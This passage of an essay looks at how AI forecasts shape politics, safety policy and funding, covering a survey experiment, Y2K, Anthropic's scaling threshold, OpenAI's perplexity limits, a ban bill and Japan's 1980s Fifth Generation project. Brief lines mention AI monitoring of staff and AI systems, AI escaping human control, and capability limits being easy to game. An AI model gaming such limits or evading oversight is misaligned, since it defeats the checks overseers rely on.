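A larger experiment from late 2024 found that people do respond to the tone of a prediction. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. Among people who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4,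 while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

But the statements did not make people more active. Readers of the optimistic and balanced statements were about 3 points less willing to sign a petition, and only around 3 percent of all participants signed a real one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why politicians had been slow to campaign on AI. They did not vary the forecast date, so their results do not show whether a grim forecast for 2028 would motivate people more than one for 2050.

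*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* argues that the real political backlash has not yet begun, because the economic shock that Amodei and others predict has not arrived. The two experiments and the November votes are consistent with this. People responded much more strongly to electricity bills they had already received than to predicted job losses.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A warning can also fail to come true because people listened to it. In the 1990s, engineers warned that many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong. Some people concluded that the engineers had exaggerated, while others thought the repairs had worked.

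When a predicted harm doesn't happen, its absence is weaker evidence against the warning if people acted to prevent it. Suppose a warning is equally likely to be sound or baseless. If it is sound, the harm has an 80 percent chance of happening when nobody acts and a 20 percent chance when people do. If it is baseless, the harm never happens. When the predicted date passes without harm, the probability that the warning was sound falls from 50 percent to 17 percent if nobody acted, but only to 44 percent if people did.

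Before excusing a warning that did not come true, we need to know whether anyone took precautions that could have prevented the harm. Amodei could credit his warning about office jobs for low US unemployment in 2030 only if governments or employers had done something large enough to keep it low. A token tax would count only if a legislature had passed it.

It also helps to compare people who took precautions with people who did not. Italy prepared much less for the year 2000 computer problem than the United States did, yet it also had few serious failures. This suggests that some of the American spending was unnecessary, although Italy benefited from software that others had already repaired. No such comparison will be possible for a warning that AI could escape human control everywhere, because every country would share the outcome.

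### A threshold, a limit and a ban

In November 2026 Anthropic treated one of its own forecasts as a reason for precaution. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that one way to reach the threshold is for the company to "observe or expect" a doubling of its pace of progress. A doubling means as much progress in one year as the company would otherwise have made in two, and AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

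On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had seen in current models. A day earlier, it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The statements are compatible because the earlier one was about a single model, while the later one was about where the company's research is heading.

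A good reason to act on expectations here is that test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced it. Anthropic admitted on 2 November that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But the company did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when, so outsiders can't check the forecast.

The forecast also doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Under its policy, the company plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems, and do more research on security and safety. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an earlier, stricter version required the company to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe. That pledge could have led to a delay after November's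 forecast, but Anthropic had dropped it in February 2026. An executive explained that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

In an essay on 12 September, Amodei urged the AI industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) contrasts this with METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. The contrast describes the company fairly, but it is a poor test of the essay's effect because METR's data ended in late October, about six weeks after the essay appeared.

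Anthropic's securities filing is a better guide to what the company will do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone and expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. A firm in that position could sincerely want everyone to slow down while going as fast as it can.

On 30 November, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people but also calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Under the proposal, The Next Web reported, developers would agree on limits that change over time and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

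The suggested measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate in a reply on 4 December, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. If developers can improve a model's abilities without improving its score, a limit on the score won't restrict them much.

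Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to the magazine *Reason*, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. *Reason* objects that the bill would make some of today's AI illegal. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

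None of these three measures has yet slowed AI development. Anthropic was still assessing what meeting the threshold implied in its November filing, OpenAI's limits are a proposal less than a week old, and the bill is not law. A proposed ban could speed up AI development at first, if developers hurried to finish their most advanced models before it took effect.

The warnings may still matter later. A limit that applied to every developer would remove much of the fear of rivals that keeps each of them from stopping, and it would be easier to agree on if the leading companies had already said publicly that they wanted one.

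### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Governments have acted on predictions of intelligent machines before. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers that could hold conversations, translate languages and reason from stored knowledge. Japanese companies were overtaking American ones in memory chips, so foreign governments took the plan seriously.

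Edward Feigenbaum, an American pioneer of expert systems, told German computer scientists in 1980 that such systems would have huge economic significance, according to Hirsch-Kreinsen's *Artificial intelligence* (2023). An expert system applies rules that programmers collect from human specialists, for example to diagnose a disease. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which warned Americans that Japan might take the lead in computing. Feigenbaum had also co-founded companies that sold AI, so, like today's developers, he had both knowledge of the field and a commercial interest in it.

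Hirsch-Kreinsen writes that the Japanese project effectively started an international race and directly spurred German AI policy. The United States, Britain and the European Community began large programmes within two years. The sums below are rounded and not adjusted for inflation.

| Programme | Money | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Japan: Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | More than ¥50 billion (about $400 million) | Working parallel computers and free software, but little that industry wanted |
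| US: Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | About $1 billion | Better speech recognition and parallel computing; a robot vehicle that drove slowly on test roads |
| UK: Alvey programme, from 1983 | About £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Closer links between universities and companies, but no British lead in computing |
| European Community: ESPRIT, first phase from 1984 | About 1.5 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor), half of it public | Cooperation between European companies, which still trailed foreign rivals |

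This spending had other motives besides fear of Japan. The American programme served military aims, and European governments had worried about IBM for years. Alvey and ESPRIT also paid for research on chips and software that had little to do with AI. But the Japanese project made all these programmes easier to justify to politicians.

None of the money produced the machines that Japan had promised. Most of the AI work relied on logic and hand-written rules, which were too rigid for ordinary language and too expensive to keep up to date. The Japanese project also built special computers to run logic programs, but by the time they worked, cheaper general-purpose machines performed as well. The race therefore had a feedback coefficient close to zero for its main goal, because the extra money mostly funded an approach that could not reach it.

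### Who stopped paying, and what survived

Companies adopted expert systems very slowly, and according to Hirsch-Kreinsen, the gap between the promises and the benefits was impossible to overlook by the late 1980s. German companies sharply cut their AI research, private funding for AI institutes fell, and officials grew sceptical. In the United States, the market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, and the Pentagon's research agency soon reduced its spending on AI.

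Something similar happened in the 1970s. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. In 1973 a report to the British government by the mathematician James Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of its promises, and Britain ended most public funding for it. Hirsch-Kreinsen notes that the criticism hardly affected AI in Germany, where the field was only just getting started.

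People often call periods of low AI funding "AI winters", but Galanos thinks the term is misleading. AI is a collection of different applications, and many of them kept improving while funding was low. The metaphor also suggests that these periods must return, as seasons do.

Jörg Siekmann, a leading German AI researcher, wrote in 1994 that the AI boom of the 1980s had left "a research structure for AI that is otherwise unequalled in Europe". During the 1990s German researchers returned to neural networks, which American researchers had largely rejected at the end of the 1960s and which are the basis of today's AI. So the exaggerated promises of the 1980s may have helped AI in the long run by training people and founding institutes, even though they were not met. The disappointment may equally have delayed work on better methods by years. Nobody can observe what would have happened with more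 modest promises and steadier funding.

The biggest difference from the 1980s is that customers are now paying. AI then depended heavily on officials and research managers, who could end a programme when they lost patience. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026 and still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. AI also now produces results, such as mathematical proofs, that are much harder to dismiss, whereas buyers of an early expert system had to trust a salesman's account of what it would eventually do.

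These differences make a sudden loss of faith less likely, but the sums at stake are far larger. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. That is about 700 times what Japan spent on its whole project, adjusted for inflation, and about six times the cash Anthropic has. The company can pay only if its revenue keeps growing quickly or investors provide more money. A few years of slow growth could therefore do more damage than AGI arriving later than predicted, even if the technology kept improving.

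### What missed dates have cost since 2023

Investors have so far shown little sign of punishing developers for missed dates. Musk's forecast that AI would "probably" be smarter than the smartest human in 2025 had already failed when xAI raised $20 billion in January 2026. The deadline for Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90 percent of code passed in September 2025, and Anthropic raised most of the $141 billion it has raised after that date. OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users when it came out in August 2025, after months of high expectations. Two months later, investors bought shares from OpenAI's staff at a $500 billion valuation, up from $300 billion that spring.

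These companies might have raised even more money if their predictions had been more accurate, so the examples can't show that missed dates didn't reduce their funding, but they do make a large reduction unlikely. Investors could see revenue rising and models improving, and someone who expects a product to be enormously valuable may not mind much if it comes a year late. The falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 had more to do with spending and disappointing results at particular companies than with failed forecasts about AGI.

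The effect on credibility is harder to measure. Journalists mocked the code forecast, and scientists said the predictions von der Leyen relied on were marketing. But the European Commission defended using them, and governments kept inviting the same chief executives to meetings. The public may have discounted early dates from the start, if Menon and Zhang are right about why the 2060 forecast worried people more.

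AI researchers have long postponed promised results without losing their audience. A German AI scientist joked in 1994 that researchers promise a result in ten years and, when the ten years are up, promise it in twenty. Developers today can justify delays more easily, because some of their predictions came true a little late, as Amodei's forecast about code did inside Anthropic.

A wrong date may harm the people who relied on it more than the person who predicted it. If the utility borrows money to open its plant in 2030 and the data centre's customers arrive in 2034, Musk can announce a new forecast, but the utility, or the households that buy its electricity, will have to pay four years of interest.
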